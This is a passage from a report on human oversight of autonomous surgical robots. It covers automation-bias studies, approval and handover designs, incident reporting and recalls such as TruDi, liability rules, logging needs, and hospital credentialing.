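If the robot waits for approval before each step, the surgeon can take as long as necessary to judge the plan but may still approve a bad one. Evidence on this risk comes from clinicians who received wrong advice from AI, or from what they believed was AI, while reading images or making diagnoses.

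The largest effect is in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. A product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust in practice, so these figures are better evidence that the bias exists than of its usual size.

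In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 readings, about 7%. The 560 readings include those in which the advice was right, so this share is not comparable with the mammography results. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. A surgeon who must approve a step while a patient bleeds would be under similar pressure.

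Teaching clinicians about AI does not eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received chatbot advice with planted errors in half of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those who received unaltered advice. In a later trial of 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, warnings raised scores by 7.6 points. The warnings combined a note on the chatbot's general accuracy with a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. A second model could similarly check each step a surgical robot proposes, provided the two models do not make the same mistakes.

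Asking clinicians whether they trust a machine is a poor substitute for testing what they do. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The same paper cites an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice, though they followed correct advice more than wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes trust collapsing after clinicians saw an AI make errors, even when it was performing as well as expected. Surgeons might likewise reject a robot's good stitches after seeing it place a bad one.

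None of these experiments involved a moving robot. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out a similar gap in ultrasound, where nobody has yet given operators deliberately wrong suggestions during a live scan.

### Choosing between the three designs

Requiring approval before each step suits irreversible actions, such as cutting a duct, if the surgeon has independent information for judging the proposal. In the HEARO ear operations, a second scan gave the surgeon such information before the drill passed the facial nerve. However, waiting five seconds for approval before each of the 17 steps in SRT-H's gallbladder task would add 85 seconds.

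The right amount of approval also depends on the task. *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (2017) found that a simple horizontal incision went best with little supervision, while more complex work improved with more human input but took longer.

Robot-initiated handover looks promising for problems that develop during a step, especially if the robot stops before asking for help. The main danger is that people may assume nothing is wrong when the robot doesn't ask. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a comparable design in diagnosis, in which an AI withheld advice that was likely to be wrong. When the AI's prediction was wrong, clinicians were correct 63% of the time alone, 53% after seeing the prediction and 62% when the AI withheld it. But withholding advice increased the number of conditions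 they missed.

Continuous watching with a stop control has the weakest support as the only safeguard. It depends on the surgeon noticing the error unprompted, which few surgeons in Ryu's study did in time. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software for gallbladder surgery, warns that even an accurate alert may be useless once a dangerous manoeuvre has begun. A stop control is still worth having, because it costs little and some failures are slow and obvious.

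### Loss of manual skill

Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021) argue in *A human in the loop in surgery automation* that surgeons will operate less and oversee more as robots become more autonomous. This is a problem for every design that falls back on a human, because surgeons would get less practice on routine cases but still have to take over the difficult ones.

The gallbladder review lists loss of skill among the risks of AI in surgery. The experiments described here cannot measure this loss, because they tested how people perform with a machine, not how well they work without one after years of relying on it. A useful study would test surgeons' manual suturing before their hospital introduced a suturing robot and every year afterwards, and compare the results with those of surgeons at hospitals without one. Until then, hospitals could have surgeons do a share of routine cases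 by hand.

### Do robots and surgeons fail in different cases?

Defenders of supervised autonomy can reply that supervision need not be perfect. If a robot makes a serious error in 2% of operations and its supervisor misses half of those errors, 1% of operations contain an uncorrected serious error. If surgeons working alone made such errors in 1.5% of operations, patients would be better off with the supervised robot.

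This argument is sound, but m has to be the miss rate for the robot's own errors. If inflamed tissue confuses both the robot and the surgeon, m will be high in the operations where the robot fails.

A trial in lung pathology gives some idea of how often an AI and its human supervisor fail on the same cases. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of those 120. Without AI, the pathologist had diagnosed only 12 of those 93 correctly and had been wrong on the other 81. Automation bias therefore did little damage, but the pathologist was a poor check on the AI, because the pathologist working alone also misdiagnosed at least two-thirds of the cases the AI got wrong.

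AI assistance still improved diagnoses more often than it worsened them, so the AI seems to have corrected the pathologists' mistakes more reliably than they caught its mistakes. Supervision could work better in surgery, where a robot may make mistakes that no surgeon would, such as closing its gripper on empty space. These should be easy to spot.

To test human supervision, researchers would need to run the same simulated operations with the robot alone, surgeons alone and surgeons supervising the robot. They would plant errors without warning, and rarely enough that the surgeons did not come to expect them. For each error, they would record whether the surgeon noticed, how long the stop took, how far the tool travelled and what it damaged. They should also count needless stops. *The robotic PIANO* suggests measuring handover time, recovery time and whether the operator knows which mode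 the robot is in.

Such a study would need about 1,180 simulated operations, which is feasible if several hospitals share the work. By the formula used for the laboratory experiments, supervisors would have to catch 59 planted errors in a row to show that they miss fewer than about 5%. The total assumes one planted error in every 20 operations.

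## Incident reports, recalls and court cases

Once a robot is in routine use, evidence about its errors comes from real incidents, not from tests that plant errors to see whether the surgeon catches them. Regulators learn about these incidents mainly from manufacturers, which are legally required to report them. Everyone else relies on regulators' databases, recall notices, journalists and lawsuits. Nearly all of this evidence concerns robots that surgeons drive or guide by hand.

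### How an incident reaches a regulator

In the United States, Part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) gives manufacturers and hospitals different reporting duties. A manufacturer has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. If the manufacturer has to act urgently to prevent substantial harm to the public, it has five working days to report. A hospital has ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. It does not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody.

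A hospital therefore does not have to tell anyone when a surgeon takes over from a robot just in time. The manufacturer must report the event only if it hears of it and considers it a malfunction, and it may not count as one if the robot worked as designed on anatomy it could not handle. Doctors' offices are exempt from the reporting duties that hospitals have. This exemption affects ARTAS iX, one of the three level 3 robots, because doctors often perform hair transplants in their offices.

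In the EU, manufacturers must report a serious incident to the national authority, normally within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in minor incidents. Member states must encourage hospitals and patients to report incidents, but each country decides whether to require hospitals to do so.

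US manufacturers report incidents on Form 3500A. The rule, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a description of the event and of how the device was involved, any relevant tests, the patient's history, and the device's brand, model and serial or lot number. The form's choices for the operator of the device are a health professional, a patient or lay user, and "other". It has no dedicated field for autonomy level, software version or human takeover. A manufacturer can mention all three in the written description, but researchers have to read the description to find them. The EU form has a field for software version but not for autonomy.

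### Why reports do not give a rate

The FDA receives several hundred thousand device reports a year, according to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, and publishes them in the MAUDE database. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns that these reports alone cannot show how often an event happens or what caused it. Many events go unreported, some reports are wrong, and one incident can produce several reports. The FDA does not verify that the device caused the harm, and the database does not record how often doctors used the device.

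Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) ran into most of these problems in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, the largest early study of surgical robots. They used language-processing software to sort 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, when US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. Manufacturers and distributors submitted 98% of the reports, which included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Dividing malfunctions by operations gives a rate of 0.46%, but hospitals that had published their own counts averaged 3%.

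Report numbers can also change for reasons that have little to do with patients. The rate averaged about 550 reports per 100,000 operations between 2004 and 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013, while injuries and deaths stayed level at around 83 per 100,000. The manufacturer had changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and the press had begun to cover the safety of robotic surgery. The reports also gave limited information about causes. Of the 86 death reports the group read individually, 27 gave no usable explanation, and half attributed the death to the ordinary risks of surgery.

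In *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, Hsieh and Huang (2025) counted 66,651 reports between January 2015 and June 2025, or 420 per 100,000 operations. Reported injuries and deaths together came to about 58 per 100,000, lower than in the earlier study. Surgery may have become safer, but a change in reporting could produce the same drop, and the number of operations is an estimate. Reported injuries were 30 times as common per operation with the single-port da Vinci SP as with the X and Xi models. A difference that large deserves investigation, although surgeons use the SP for a different mix of operations and a newer machine may attract more reports.

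The manufacturer can count these events much more completely. Pham (2025), in *Robotic Surgery and Patient Safety*, describes an analysis of Intuitive's data on all 1,835,192 operations with the X and Xi in 2022. The robot issued at least one troubleshooting alert in 2.45% of them, or about 45,000. Teams abandoned 70 procedures per 100,000, whereas Hsieh and Huang found 2.1 per 100,000 in MAUDE. The periods differ, and the definitions may too, but a gap of more than thirtyfold suggests that most abandoned procedures are missing from the public database.

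*Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system* (Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani, 2025) pooled 25 studies covering 3.3 million operations. The robot or its instruments malfunctioned in 1.0% of operations, and a malfunction injured the patient in 0.01%. These figures are useful evidence of how often a surgeon-controlled robot breaks down, but they have little bearing on how often an autonomous robot would cut the wrong tissue while working properly.

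### How much of the trouble comes from software

Alemzadeh and colleagues classed 5% of reports as "system errors", which the robot raises when its safety checks detect a fault it cannot recover from. The fault may be mechanical, so the 5% is not the share due to software. In 330 of the 536 system-error reports, the team converted the operation to a non-robotic technique. Another 1,078 reports described instruments that moved without a command, failed to respond or were not recognised by the robot. These included 52 injuries and two deaths.

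Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 adverse events in US reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021. Hardware failures during the operation made up 55.7% of them.

Counting incident reports by their official codes can understate software faults. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) covers 140 reports on robots and navigation systems for joint replacement. Eleven described the same fault in Smith & Nephew's NAVIO/Cori knee robot, whose software failed to warn that a planned cut would notch the front of the thigh bone, which can lead to a fracture. Seven of the eleven arrived on one day, probably in a batch. Only three were coded as software, and the other eight were spread over three other codes. By code, software accounted for seven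 of the 139 reports on the four main product groups, or 5%. Adding the eight notch-warning reports filed under other codes raises the share to 11%.

The Australian reports also bear on bounded action. Stryker's MAKO arm resists the surgeon's hand at the edge of the planned cut, but nine of the 45 reports on it described cuts beyond the planned limits, in some cases 1.5 to 3 millimetres too deep. Without a count of operations, nobody can say how common this is. The reports do show that a software boundary may not prevent cuts outside the plan, for instance if the system has the wrong position for the bone. In eight of 15 reports on an older Zimmer navigation system, the display disagreed with the surgical result and no error message appeared, so a supervisor relying on alarms would have missed the problem.

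A February 2026 Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, found at least 1,401 US reports from 2021 to October 2025 about medical devices that use AI. Most of these devices are not robots. At least 115 of the reports, about 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 study, sorted reports with an international coding system in which one category covers both ordinary programs and AI. That category does not show whether a learned model was at fault, even when a report is coded correctly.

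Recalls usually follow an investigation, so they are better evidence of cause. An FDA recall can be a repair or a software fix at the hospital, as well as a return of the device. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* lists 162 recalls with 17 root causes. Three of these causes concern software, including its design and change control. Reuters also cites a study by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, in which 43% of 182 recalls of AI devices came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

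The cause recorded for a recall can still mislead. In November 2025 Intuitive told hospitals to stop using certain da Vinci robots because a software error had let arms stay in service after they failed a diagnostic test for a bent screw that might eventually break. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026) covers 219 units and lists the cause as "process control", so a count of software recalls based on that field would miss this one. By contrast, FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MIRA SURGICAL SYSTEM* (2025), which covers three units, lists "software design" as the cause of a delay between the surgeon's hand controls and the robot's arms.

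None of these studies sorts events by autonomy level. Surgeons control the da Vinci robots by hand, and the Australian devices mostly guide or restrain a surgeon's cut. In the closest case to a robot acting on its own, a software error could send the arm of a brain-surgery robot to the wrong position (Medtech Insight, *Software Issue Brings Recall Of Zimmer ROSA*). Few cleared robots work at levels 2 and 3, so a small number of reports about them would not be evidence that they are safe.

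### The TruDi reports

The case that drew most attention in 2026 concerns TruDi, a navigation device rather than a robot. It shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head, but the surgeon moves the instruments. Acclarent, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that made TruDi at the time, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the device. According to the company, the software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

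Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in roughly three years before the change, and at least 100 afterwards. Of the first eight, seven were of malfunctions and one was of an injury. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of the reports, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

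Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the device or its AI and any injury.

Reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation did not change. Reuters gives no count of operations, so the comparison cannot show that TruDi became more dangerous or that AI was the reason, but the increase is a good reason to investigate. An investigator would need the number of operations in each period, the software version used, and whether the surgeon had the AI feature switched on. Reports on rival navigation systems over the same years would also help, since a similar rise would suggest a general change in reporting.

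TruDi also had a documented software fault that may have had nothing to do with AI. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), the system displayed the tip of one instrument, a curette, in the wrong place after an update. The listed risks include a fluid leak and damage to the base of the skull, much like the injuries in the reports. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change", and the notice does not mention AI. Some of the later reports could therefore come from an ordinary programming error, so they are not necessarily evidence about AI.

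Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. One suit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. The same surgeon operated on both patients and received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024. Reuters could not verify the suits' allegations, and both cases were ongoing at the time of its report.

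### What courts have decided

German patients who blamed ROBODOC for damaged nerves and muscles brought some of the first lawsuits over a robot that cuts by itself. In one of these cases, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2006 that a doctor who uses a new method whose risks are not yet fully known must tell the patient that unknown risks may exist. The patient still lost because the surgeons had warned about nerve damage, which was the injury that occurred. The court ruled on consent and did not decide whether the robot was defective.

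In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Supreme Court of Washington State considered what a manufacturer must tell a hospital. The case concerned a surgeon's first unsupervised prostate removal with a da Vinci robot. The patient was heavier than Intuitive advised for a surgeon's early cases. He suffered a torn rectum and other serious complications, and died about four years later. The surgeon and the hospital settled, and a jury found for Intuitive.

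The court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that Intuitive had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. Manufacturers of medical products can usually rely on the doctor to pass warnings on to the patient. The court held that this rule did not remove the duty to warn the hospital, which needs to know the robot's dangers because it buys the robot and decides who may use it. The decision binds only courts in Washington, but the reasoning seems even stronger for an autonomous robot, because a hospital cannot choose competent supervisors unless it knows which failures they have to catch and how much time they will have.

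Most lawsuits over robotic surgery are about the surgeon's work. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 US malpractice cases from 2006 to 2021. The most common claim was negligent surgery, and in the later half of the period 77.8% of outcomes were verdicts for the defence. Court cases are a poor guide to how often robots cause harm, because many injured patients never sue and settlements often leave the cause undecided. In one reviewed case, a patient's liver was torn, allegedly when a da Vinci arm moved by itself. The claim was for both malfunction and improper use, and was settled for $700,000.

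### Dividing fault when the robot performs the step

No special law of robot liability exists in the United States. A patient has to fit the injury into existing rules, under which surgeons and hospitals are liable for negligence and manufacturers for defective products or inadequate warnings. For a robot that mills bone along an approved plan, the main possibilities are these:

| What went wrong | Who is most likely liable | What the patient would need to show |
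|---|---|---|
| The approved plan put the cut in the wrong place | Surgeon | A competent surgeon would have rejected the plan |
| The leg visibly shifted and nobody stopped the mill | Surgeon | The surgeon had time to notice and stop it |
| The hospital assigned an untrained supervisor | Hospital | Training would probably have prevented the injury |
| The software lost track of the bone and kept cutting | Manufacturer | The robot was defective |
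| The manual left out a known hazard | Manufacturer | A proper warning would have changed what the surgeon or hospital did |

Injuries often have several causes, and in many states a jury can divide the fault by percentage. Keenan and colleagues describe a verdict over a death after a robotic hysterectomy that assigned 40% of the fault to the surgeon, 40% to a staffing agency and 20% to the hospital. With an autonomous robot, the manufacturer would more often share the fault, since its engineers would have made decisions that surgeons now make during the operation.

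If greater autonomy pushes a robot into the FDA's full approval route, its manufacturer would control more of the operation but be harder to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of a device that has gone through full approval. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer violated the FDA's requirements. Manufacturers of devices cleared by the 510(k) route have much less protection. The stricter testing required for full approval partly makes up for the limits on lawsuits, but it doesn't help patients whose injuries the testing failed to predict.

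### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The main changes for robots concern software:

- Software is explicitly a product, including AI that a robot company buys from another firm. The developer of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the robot.
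- The manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale from updates under its control. It is also responsible if it fails to supply an update needed for safety.
- When judging whether a robot is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale.
- A company or hospital that substantially modifies a robot outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer.

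The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a patient presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the robot was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

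Robots already on the market remain under the old rules, and an ordinary update after that date probably does not change this. National negligence law will still govern claims against surgeons. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in cases involving AI. A patient who cannot tell whether the robot or the surgeon caused an injury may therefore have to bring two claims under different rules.

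### Reconstructing who was in control

One argument for holding whoever controls a step liable for the harm it causes is fairness to the surgeon. Another is that whoever controls the step can best prevent the harm, and having to pay for it gives them a reason to do so. If a robot moves faster than people can react, this rule would put most of the liability on the manufacturer.

The objection is that the rule depends on a fact that may be missing. Suppose a robot is sewing bowel, the surgeon presses the stop pedal, and the needle tears a vessel. If the surgeon pressed the pedal half a second before the tear and the robot kept moving, the manufacturer looks responsible. If the surgeon pressed it half a second after the tear, the question is whether the surgeon should have reacted sooner. When the robot's clock and the video recorder's differ by a second, nobody can tell which came first. The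 TruDi litigation has a similar gap. A lawyer for one patient told the judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The records are evidence of what the surgeon believed, but the court would also need to know what was on the screen.

This objection is serious but mostly fixable, because a robot can record nearly everything it does. Alemzadeh and colleagues were already calling for better logging in 2016. To settle who was in control, a robot's log would need at least:

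- the software and model versions, settings and latest calibration
- the plan the software proposed, any changes the surgeon made, and the time of approval
- who or what controlled each instrument at every moment, including each handover and whether the human or the robot started it
- the camera images and force readings the robot received, what it identified in them, and how confident it was
- the movement and force the software commanded, and what the arm actually did
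- every warning, as the surgeon saw or heard it
- every use of the pedals, hand controls and stop button, and the time the instrument came to rest.

All of these need one synchronised clock and protection against later editing. Even then, a log will not show whether the surgeon was paying attention, or whether a reasonable surgeon would have recognised the danger. Video of the team could help with the first question, but it would intrude on the privacy of staff and patients.

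Once the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act apply to medical devices, robots covered by the Act will have to log events automatically. The logs must be kept for at least six months. Under the Product Liability Directive, a patient generally has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, so decisive evidence in the logs could be deleted before the claim begins.

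Manufacturers can collect such records on a large scale, as Intuitive has done for 1.8 million operations, but access is a further problem because the manufacturer is also a likely defendant. The EU's presumption against companies that withhold evidence gives manufacturers a reason to keep and produce their logs. A simpler safeguard would be for the robot to give the hospital a complete, readable copy of its log at the end of each operation.

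## Hospital rules, surveys and interviews

After a regulator authorises a robot, the hospital decides with little outside direction whether to buy it, which clinicians may use it and on which patients. *Robotic Surgery*, a note from the insurer MedPro, explains that hospitals set their own standards for training and approving surgeons who use robots because no universal approach exists.

Surgical bodies and hospitals wrote most of the published rules for robots that a surgeon drives. To see how well these rules fit a robot that acts on its own, suppose a hospital wants its first bone-milling robot, for knee replacements.

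### The purchase

Burke, Devine and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic surgery governance structures*, searched worldwide for independent guidance on how a hospital should run a robotic programme. They found three documents, all from UK surgical bodies. Each recommends a dedicated group to oversee training, grant permission to operate and audit results. Burke and colleagues suggest that the group include a senior manager, a lead surgeon from each department that uses robots, an anaesthetist, theatre staff, and IT and engineering staff, and that it meet at least every three months.

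The committee could take its questions for the manufacturer from *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, September 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, which brings together health systems, technology companies and patient groups. The guidance tells hospitals to ask how the developer tested a tool, how it looked for bias, and whether the developer will validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. For the bone mill, the committee should also ask how often surgeons abandoned the robot and at what stage. If the manufacturer's trial excluded very heavy patients or badly deformed knees, the hospital could exclude them too, at least at first.

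The guidance does not mention robots. It covers tools that apply "predictive, generative, combined methods" to care or administration, which would include the software that aims Maestro's camera but arguably not a bone-milling robot under conventional control. A hospital that sends only machine-learning products to its AI committee could therefore examine the camera software closely without reviewing the bone-milling robot.

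### Which surgeons may use it

Hospitals first check a clinician's licence, training and record (credentialing), then decide which procedures that clinician may perform there (privileging).

At Deaconess Hospital, a surgeon new to robots completes the manufacturer's computer tutorial, shows proficiency on a simulator if one is available, and spends four hours practising on inanimate training aids. The surgeon then assists at the bedside in at least two operations and performs three supervised by a proctor, an experienced surgeon. Stony Brook Medicine's published criteria (2019) also require applicants to hold privileges for the same operation by conventional methods. To keep robotic privileges there, a surgeon needs ten robotic cases every two years and a satisfactory quality review.

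Other bodies ask for quite different amounts of experience. The table draws on a review of written policies from 42 US hospitals, on Burke and colleagues for the two UK bodies, and on Keenan and colleagues for the urologists' society.

| Source of the requirement | Supervised operations before working alone | Operations to keep the privilege |
|---|---|---|
| 42 US hospitals | Average 3.2, range 1 to 10 | Average 7.2 a year, range 1 to 15 |
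| Society of Urologic Robotic Surgeons | 3 to 5 | 20 to 24 a year |
| Royal College of Surgeons of England | 10, or 5 after a robotic fellowship | 20 a year |
| Association of Upper Gastrointestinal Surgery of Great Britain and Ireland | No fixed number; until surgeon and proctor agree | None given |

Of the 42 hospitals, 34 had rules for keeping privileges, but only 11 limited how long a surgeon could go without a robotic case. *Expert Consensus Recommendations for Robotic Surgery Credentialing* (Stefanidis, Huffman and colleagues, 2022) cites this kind of variation as a reason for common criteria and describes existing policies as largely inadequate to ensure proficiency.

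Hospitals have written down more of their rules for credentialing robotic surgeons. *Credentialing and Patient Safety in Robotic Gynecologic Surgery* compares surveys from 2013 and 2021. The share of fully trained gynaecologists who reported a formal protocol for obtaining robotic credentials rose from 70% to 93%, and the share who reported one for maintaining them rose from 27% to 90%. Most said their hospital required one to five proctored cases, but by 2021, 70% of them believed that a surgeon needs more than 20 cases to become independent.

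Nobody knows which number a credentialing rule should require. The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery (2024)* acknowledges that no data link credentialing to surgeons' performance or patients' outcomes. The numbers are conventions, and a hospital with a strict rule cannot yet show that the rule improves its patients' outcomes.

None of these requirements deals with a robot that acts on its own. One reason is that, as *Training and credentialing in robotic general surgery* points out, surgeons control all the robots in general surgery. Burke and colleagues also excluded orthopaedic surgery from their search, so the review would have missed any rules that orthopaedic departments may have for bone mills.

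The number of operations a surgeon has done is an especially poor test of their ability to supervise a robot. Surgeons who control the robot themselves get practice in every case, but those supervising a robot that does the cutting protect the patient by noticing a failure and finishing by hand, which most cases give them no chance to do. In Frankfurt, five of 100 ROBODOC knee replacements were converted to manual surgery. At that rate, a surgeon has a 14% chance of having to take over at least once in three proctored cases, and a 40% chance in ten. After training, a surgeon doing seven operations a year would have to take over about once every three years.

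The hospital would do better to stage failures on a simulator or artificial bone and require the surgeon to handle each one. A surgeon who cannot replace a knee by hand is a poor backup, so Stony Brook's rule about conventional privileges also becomes more important.

### Staff, consent and the first patient

The hospital next needs a proctor. The American Urological Association's *Robotic Surgery (Urologic) SOP* requires proctors to have done at least 50 robotic cases, including at least 20 similar to the one they will supervise. The English college asks for more than 100 cases on the same platform and the ability to take over the operation. For a newly authorised robot, the only surgeons with that much experience may be those who worked on the manufacturer's trials. Burke and colleagues already see a conflict of interest in the current practice of manufacturers recommending proctors.

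The rest of the team also needs defined roles. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) predicts that scrub nurses will supervise assistive robots while surgeons remain in overall charge. It warns that staff may become unsure who is in charge when decisions come from an AI model. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends specifying who starts a task, who approves an escalation and who carries out a rescue. In the knee operation, a nurse may see the leg shift before the surgeon does, so the hospital should let any member of the team stop the mill without asking first.

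The surgeon then has to obtain the patient's consent. Chappell and Teven (2023), in *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, discuss an invented patient who worries that a machine will perform parts of her operation. They argue that the surgeon must tell her when the automated parts occur and what the surgeon does during them. If she still prefers the older operation, the surgeon should respect that choice even if the evidence favours the robot, and refer her to a colleague if necessary.

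Keenan and colleagues add that surgeons must disclose their own experience with the procedure. The Joint Commission and the coalition advise hospitals to tell patients when AI directly affects their care, but only "when appropriate", and to obtain consent "where and when relevant". They leave each hospital to decide what those phrases cover.

Patients seem to want a lot of detail. For *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. When asked what they would need to know before agreeing to such an operation, 98% chose how the surgeon would use the robot, 88% the risk of unexpected complications and 86% the team's experience. Three-quarters wanted to know how the surgeon would deal with a robot failure. Wu and colleagues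 also cite a survey in which 383 patients were more likely than surgeons to consider each type of information essential. Surgeons who rely on their own sense of what matters will therefore probably tell patients less than they want to know.

An honest explanation of the bone mill would include the fact that the randomised knee trials found no lasting advantage in function over manual surgery. The hospital may be reluctant to say this after an expensive purchase.

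The proctor attends the operation with the patient's agreement. Under the English college's rules, the surgeon, the proctor, the scrub nurse and the anaesthetist each sign off the case. Requiring all four signatures makes it harder to pass a surgeon whom the nurse thought unsafe, though a junior nurse may find it difficult to refuse to sign.

### Updates and suspension

The hospital's responsibility continues after the first operation. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to specify in the contract who monitors performance, and to keep a channel open for the vendor to report model changes that might call for an unplanned check. These reports are most valuable for a robot with a predetermined change control plan, because the hospital may be the first outside the company to check an update.

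Hospitals differ in how much they can check an update. A large teaching hospital could run the new version on artificial bone and compare the cuts with those made by the old version. A small hospital with one robot and a full operating list might only be able to read the release notes and watch the next few cases more closely. It could still negotiate the right to postpone an update until staff have had time to prepare.

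Rules on when to stop using a robot lack detail. Burke and colleagues want a way to call an urgent meeting after an adverse event, but they leave the criteria to each committee. Some criteria are easy to write in advance. For example, the bone mill should stay out of use after any unexplained movement or any cut outside the approved plan until an engineer finds the cause. Takeovers are harder to judge because some are normal. If a hospital expects to abandon the robot in 5% of operations, three or more takeovers in the first ten would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. That is a reasonable trigger for a pause, and a committee can agree on it before loyalty to a surgeon or money already spent influences the decision.

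Hospitals could also learn from each other's near misses. The joint guidance encourages confidential reporting to an independent body of AI-related events, including near misses and serious loss of performance after an update. Such a scheme could capture takeovers that the FDA never hears about, but only if busy staff filed reports.

### Certification in 2026

US hospitals need accreditation by the Joint Commission to bill insurers. The AI guidance was not part of the accreditation requirements in April 2026, according to the Academic Pediatric Association's *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), which suggests that it might still influence liability and that many hospitals would find it aspirational.

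The Joint Commission followed up with a voluntary certificate in June 2026. 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use of AI Healthcare Certification* lists the five areas it covers: governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, performance monitoring, and transparency and training. The certificate applies to the hospital's procedures and does not certify any product. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the coalition published playbooks for hospitals at about the same time, with sections on risk assessment, managing outside suppliers and the whole life of a tool.

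Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network, was the first health system to earn the Joint Commission's certificate for responsible use of AI, which it announced in *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026). Its chief digital officer described the assessment in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked one AI tool from the inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the contract, evaluation data and risk rating, then asked staff whether and how they used it.

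This method would suit a surgical robot because an assessor tracing the bone mill could ask a night-shift nurse where the stop control is and what happens to the leg after someone presses it. But the published outline does not require assessors to choose a robot, so a hospital could hold the certificate without an assessor having looked at one.

### Robots on wards and in homes

Outside the operating room, robots mostly talk to patients, monitor them, give them reminders and fetch items. Their errors are usually less dangerous than surgical errors, but a patient may be alone with the robot when one occurs. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027) reviewed 93 monitoring and assistive systems and sorted them by how far each goes from sensing to acting. Its search excluded surgical robots.

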